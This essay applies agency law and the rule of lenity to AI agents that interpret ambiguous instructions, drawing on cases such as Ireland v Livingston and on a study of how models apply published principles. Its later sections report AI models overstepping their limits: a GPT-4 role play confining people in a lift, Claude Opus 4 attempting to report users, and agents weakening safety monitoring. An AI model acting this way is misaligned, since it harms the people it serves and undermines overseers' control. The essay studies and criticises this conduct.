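The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006) is the standard summary of American agency law. An agent has actual authority to do something if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes from what the principal has communicated that the principal wants it done. Section 2.02 extends this authority to acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". For example, a mechanic who has agreed to repair a car's brakes doesn't need separate permission to use a half-inch socket, but could hardly claim permission to open a laboratory and develop new braking technology.

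This test resembles faithful agency more than lenity, because the agent tries to work out what the principal wants and the test's wording does not favour the narrower answer. The agent can also use more evidence than many courts would, such as a remark the principal made yesterday, whereas a textualist judge ignores what a bill's sponsor said in committee. Because the test applies as of when the agent acts, a manager's latest message can override the original instruction.

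The word "reasonably" can still give an agent grounds for forbearance. Suppose an agent told to "remove the inactive accounts" thinks the manager is twice as likely to have meant deleting them as taking the customers off the mailing list. Those odds would be good enough for choosing the colour of a newsletter, but they seem too low for destroying records that nobody can restore, since most managers would be angry with an employee who had taken that chance. On this view, caution about drastic steps is part of working out what the principal wants, and it doesn't need the separate constitutional justification that Barrett requires of a canon. But it covers only harm that the principal would mind. If the manager is indifferent to the customers' unspent gift credit, a reasonable belief about the manager's wishes gives the agent no reason to protect it.

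### *Ireland v Livingston*

Sometimes an agent acts on a reasonable reading of its instructions that the principal didn't intend, and someone has to bear the loss. The leading case is the House of Lords' *Ireland v Livingston* (1872). Livingston, a Liverpool merchant, wrote to agents in Mauritius asking them to ship him 500 tons of sugar within a price limit, and added that 50 tons more or less didn't matter. The agents could get only about 400 tons at that price and shipped that, but Livingston refused the cargo. The Lords held that his letter could fairly be read as letting the agents buy what they could, and that he had to accept the sugar because they had acted on that reading in good faith.

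Banks rely on the same principle when they handle letters of credit. A letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay a seller who presents certain documents. Instructions often pass through more than one bank, and a bank that pays against the wrong documents may not be reimbursed. In *Fortis Bank S.A./N.V. v Indian Overseas Bank* (2009), an English High Court case, a Belgian bank had paid for shipments of scrap metal to India. The Indian bank that had issued the letters of credit refused to reimburse it, partly because some of the documents named the wrong company. Mr Justice Hamblen found that the documents were in order. He added that if the instructions did require a different name, they were ambiguous, and the Belgian bank had acted on a reasonable reading of them. He quoted the industry standard, under which the customer who applies for the credit "bears the risk of any ambiguity in its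 instructions".

A bank that misreads clear words gets no such protection. One letter of credit required the seller to certify that the documents would travel by courier "at our cost", but the seller's certificate put the cost on the issuing bank. The claimants argued that "our" could refer to either the seller or the bank. Hamblen disagreed. The seller was giving the certificate, so "our" plainly meant the seller.

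In these cases the person who wrote the unclear words bears the risk, as the government does under lenity. But under lenity the government loses the power to punish, so the narrow reading prevails, whereas a principal who gives an unclear order must accept what the agent did, even if the agent chose the broader reading.

A rule that favours the people affected by an agent's actions doesn't always favour a narrow reading of the agent's authority. In *International Paper Co. v. Spicer* (1906), a New York paper company had told its Sydney agents that all contracts were to "be submitted for approval". On the narrow reading, the agents could only pass on offers. The High Court of Australia applied *Ireland v Livingston* and held that the clause could also reasonably mean that the agents could make provisional contracts, which would bind the company unless it objected. The buyers wanted the agents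 to have had more authority because they were suing the company for breaking a contract, whereas the online shop's customers would want its agent to have less.

The rule in *Ireland v Livingston* is also less useful to an AI agent than to a human one. It saves human agents from being left with a cargo that nobody will pay for, but an AI agent has no money to lose. If courts extended the rule to AI, it would presumably protect the company that supplies the agent, which could leave the shop to bear the loss from a reasonable but disastrous reading of "remove". The rule also applies only after the agent has acted, and because it protects an agent who chose either of two reasonable readings, it doesn't help the agent choose between them.

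### When the agent has to ask

A court can't ask the legislature what an unclear statute means. The members who voted for it may disagree or have left office, and a clarifying statute usually governs only later conduct. But an agent can often ask its principal, and this has limited the protection that agents get from *Ireland v Livingston*. In the English Court of Appeal's *European Asian Bank A.G. v. Punjab and Sind Bank* (1983), Lord Justice Robert Goff said that an agent must act reasonably in relying on its own reading. If the ambiguity is obvious on the face of the document and there is time, the agent may have to ask the principal first, especially since modern communications make that easy.

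The earlier agents had a better excuse for not asking their principals. A letter from Mauritius took weeks to reach Liverpool, and the buyers' lawyers in the Australian case said that a customer could wait several months for an answer from New York. Even now, a bank handling a letter of credit has to accept or reject documents promptly and, as an earlier judge quoted in *Fortis* put it, "without opportunity for prolonged inquiry". Letting agents act on any reasonable reading makes sense when they can't get an answer in time. An AI agent can usually message its principal in a second, so it has a weaker claim to the same freedom.

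Extending the formula for judges shows how much difference asking makes. As before, the expected harm is *k*(1 − *p*) for the drastic reading and *p* for the mild one. If asking settles the matter but does harm *c* on the same scale, the agent should ask whenever *c* is smaller than both of those harms.

For example, suppose the shop's agent is 90% sure that the manager meant deletion, and that wrongly deleting the accounts is three times as bad as wrongly keeping them. The expected harm is 0.3 if it deletes them and 0.9 if it keeps them, so a judge facing the same odds would choose the broad reading. But if asking does only 0.1 of harm, it is better than either. Agents that can ask therefore need lenity less often than courts do. They should also pause in some cases where even a fairly cautious court would go ahead.

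An agent that queries every instruction wastes its principal's time, and a manager who gets fifty requests a day may start approving them unread. English courts have had to decide when a bank, which acts as its customer's agent in making a payment, has doubts serious enough that it must ask about the payment first. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023), fraudsters had tricked a customer into telling her bank to send them money, and she argued that the bank should have protected her. The UK Supreme Court rejected her argument, holding that a bank must carry out a customer's clear instruction promptly, however unwise the payment may be. According to Mondaq's *UK Supreme Court clarifies the scope of Quincecare duty* (2023), the bank's duty of care arises only if the validity or content of the instruction is unclear, or if the instruction leaves the bank a choice about how to carry it out.

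The barrister Ian Bergson (2026), in *Tacking fraud*, argues that banks have no general duty to investigate and must make inquiries only when something they already know gives them reason to. He also discusses a case about banks that receive the proceeds of fraud, in which the Privy Council, a British court of appeal, required inquiries where there was a "serious possibility" that someone else had a right to the money. That is more than a mere possibility but less than a probability.

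The comparison is loose because most of these cases are about whether an instruction is genuine, not what it means. Still, "serious possibility" seems a sensible threshold for drastic readings too. A one-in-ten chance that the manager wanted to keep the accounts is a serious possibility, even though deletion is the more likely meaning. But an agent told to tidy up a document's headings doesn't need to ask whether its principal wants the whole document deleted.

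Asking a question doesn't resolve an agent's doubt if nobody answers. In the Australian case, the court held that a jury could treat the paper company's silence as agreement if the company had failed to object within a reasonable time. That is fair to a company that knows its agents are taking orders, but a manager who is asleep when an agent writes "I will delete the accounts in ten minutes unless you object" has not agreed to anything. Something like lenity is most useful when an agent has a real doubt, can't get an answer and has to act. It can then choose whichever step is easier to reverse.

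### Published rules as notice to principals

Developers also train their models on general rules that apply regardless of who the principal is. He and colleagues adapted the rules in their study from a list that Anthropic published for Claude in May 2023 and has since replaced. In their paraphrase, one rule requires a reply to "demonstrate caution and conservative judgment", and another requires it to "demonstrate flexibility and clearly prefer human control". A third requires the model to minimise assumptions about the user that the conversation doesn't support.

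None of the three resembles fair notice, because none depends on whether anyone was warned. The preference for human control is closest to legislative supremacy, since it leaves decisions to people. The rule about assumptions is similar to Holmes's refusal in *McBoyle* to guess what Congress would have written. The rule about caution resembles forbearance, or perhaps the older idea of tenderness, because it calls for restraint without specifying whom it is meant to protect.

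These rules, however, were not written for agents. Another rule on the list barred the model from implying that it could "take actions other than writing a response". Rules about what to write don't settle how an agent should interpret permission to delete things. He and colleagues point out that such lists also contain conflicting rules, since an instruction to be as helpful as possible often clashes with rules about safety. In the training method they describe, the model criticised each of its replies using one randomly chosen principle, so the procedure ranked neither caution nor helpfulness above the other.

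Publishing the rules might still give principals the notice that their own instructions don't. A manager who knew that an agent was supposed to be cautious could expect it to unsubscribe the customers and leave their accounts alone. Banking suggests that this can work. The letters of credit in *Fortis* were expressly subject to published international rules, so everyone involved could find out in advance how banks would treat the documents. But the bankers and traders who use those rules are as specialised an audience as the securities traders in Shadgett's example. Most people who use an AI agent will probably never read its developer's principles, so publication gives them only an opportunity to know the rules, as it does for most citizens with the law.

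A developer's rule, like the forest service's sign about mushrooms, can only give a warning, so it can't show that a particular manager has decided to delete anything.

### Testing canons on language models

Even principals who study the rules may not be able to predict how a model will apply them. He and colleagues measured how far their five models disagreed about a rule by entropy, averaged over 5,000 chatbot conversations. If a share *q* of the models says that a reply complies with the rule, the entropy for that conversation is

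−*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*).

This is 0 when all five models agree, about 0.72 when one dissents, and about 0.97 when they split three to two.

The rules about assumptions, caution and human control were among the five that caused the most disagreement. The table shows their average entropy with no interpretive strategy and with four of the twelve strategies.

| Strategy given to the models | Minimise assumptions | Show caution | Prefer human control |
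|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Follow the ordinary meaning of the words | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Follow the rule's purpose | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| Don't stretch the rule to cases it doesn't address | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Treat anything left off a list as deliberately excluded | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.43 |

The margins of error are 0.02 or 0.03, so some of these differences mean little, but others are substantial. Telling the models to follow a rule's words reduced disagreement about human control from 0.64 to 0.50, while telling them to follow its purpose didn't help. The pattern was reversed for caution. A developer who wants principals to be able to predict how a model will apply its rules therefore can't use one canon for all of them.

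He et al. did not test lenity. Their closest strategy was to avoid stretching a rule to cases it doesn't address. But that is the restraint in *Wiltberger*, which doesn't help a reader choose between two fair readings of the same words.

Lenity would also have been hard to test this way. The models only had to decide whether a finished reply complied with a rule. Neither answer led to drastic action, and nobody stood to gain from a lenient reading. A better test would give agents the same unclear instruction in settings that vary in how easily a mistake can be reversed, and record whether they act, hold back or ask.

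The study also tested rewriting the rules as a remedy, much as a legislature might amend an unclear statute. One model judged the conversations under all twelve strategies, and another reworded the rules to make the verdicts agree. The average entropy of a rule about minimising threats to humanity fell from 0.41 to 0.03. But the new wording didn't always keep the old meaning. One version of a rule about long-term risks to humanity required every reply to include a song or rhyme promoting safety, and nearly all of the seven people who compared it with the original thought the meaning had changed. The new rule gave clear notice of a requirement that nobody had decided to adopt. Making rules easier to apply consistently therefore serves fair notice, but it doesn't ensure that the model follows what the rule's author decided.

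### Principals who want initiative

He and colleagues also reproduce an exchange in which OpenAI's GPT-4 played a lift-operating robot bound by Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. During a lockdown for a deadly virus, a couple got in and asked for the lobby. GPT-4 shut the doors and kept them inside, reasoning that they were safer there. Sixteen hours later, one of them was crying and it was still refusing to release them. This was only role play with an old model, but it illustrates how a model can read a rule meant to protect people as permission to do something drastic to them.

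Later models have gone beyond their instructions in more realistic settings. Anthropic's researchers said in 2025 that Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to report users to the authorities for behaviour it considered egregiously immoral, although the company had not explicitly trained it to do so. In October 2026, ABC News reported that OpenAI had described agents that treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring.

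An agent might defend such a step as "incidental" to its task, the term used in section 2.02. Almost anything that removes an obstacle could be called incidental, so the limit has to come from the word "reasonably". If a fire alarm keeps interrupting the brake repair, disconnecting it would help the mechanic finish, but no mechanic could reasonably believe that the garage's owner wanted that.

Still, many principals want initiative, because an agent that keeps stopping to ask saves them little work. This is the practical side of Kahan's objection about delegation. Agency law also supports initiative, since section 2.02 lets an agent take incidental steps that the principal never mentioned. A similar International Chamber of Commerce standard for letters of credit lets the issuing bank "supplement or develop" the applicant's instructions as far as is necessary or desirable to make the credit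 usable, unless the applicant expressly says otherwise.

The usual reply, that a manager can waive a cautious default, doesn't settle which default is better, because a principal can also override a default that assumes initiative. A manager could, for instance, allow the agent to delete any record that has a backup. Under the banking standard, the agent is assumed to have initiative until the principal withdraws it.

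It seems better to compare what happens to principals who don't know about the default. As with the two readings of "remove", an unnecessary question inconveniences them only slightly, while a deleted account may be impossible to recover. A sensible default would therefore let agents take incidental, reversible steps without asking but require them to ask before drastic ones. This is close to what section 2.02 already requires, if the more harm a mistake would do, the stronger an agent's grounds must be for believing that the principal wants the step.

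People who find the questions tedious may also switch them all off at once. Such a blanket waiver, like a legislature's order to read every criminal statute broadly, is poor evidence of a decision about any particular case. A narrower permission, such as permission to delete records that have a backup, is much better evidence of what the principal has decided.

The permission must also come from someone with the right to give it. Safety monitoring exists partly to protect a company and the public from the agent. An employee who assigns a routine task usually has no power to waive that protection, so even their explicit instruction to turn the monitoring off might not be enough.
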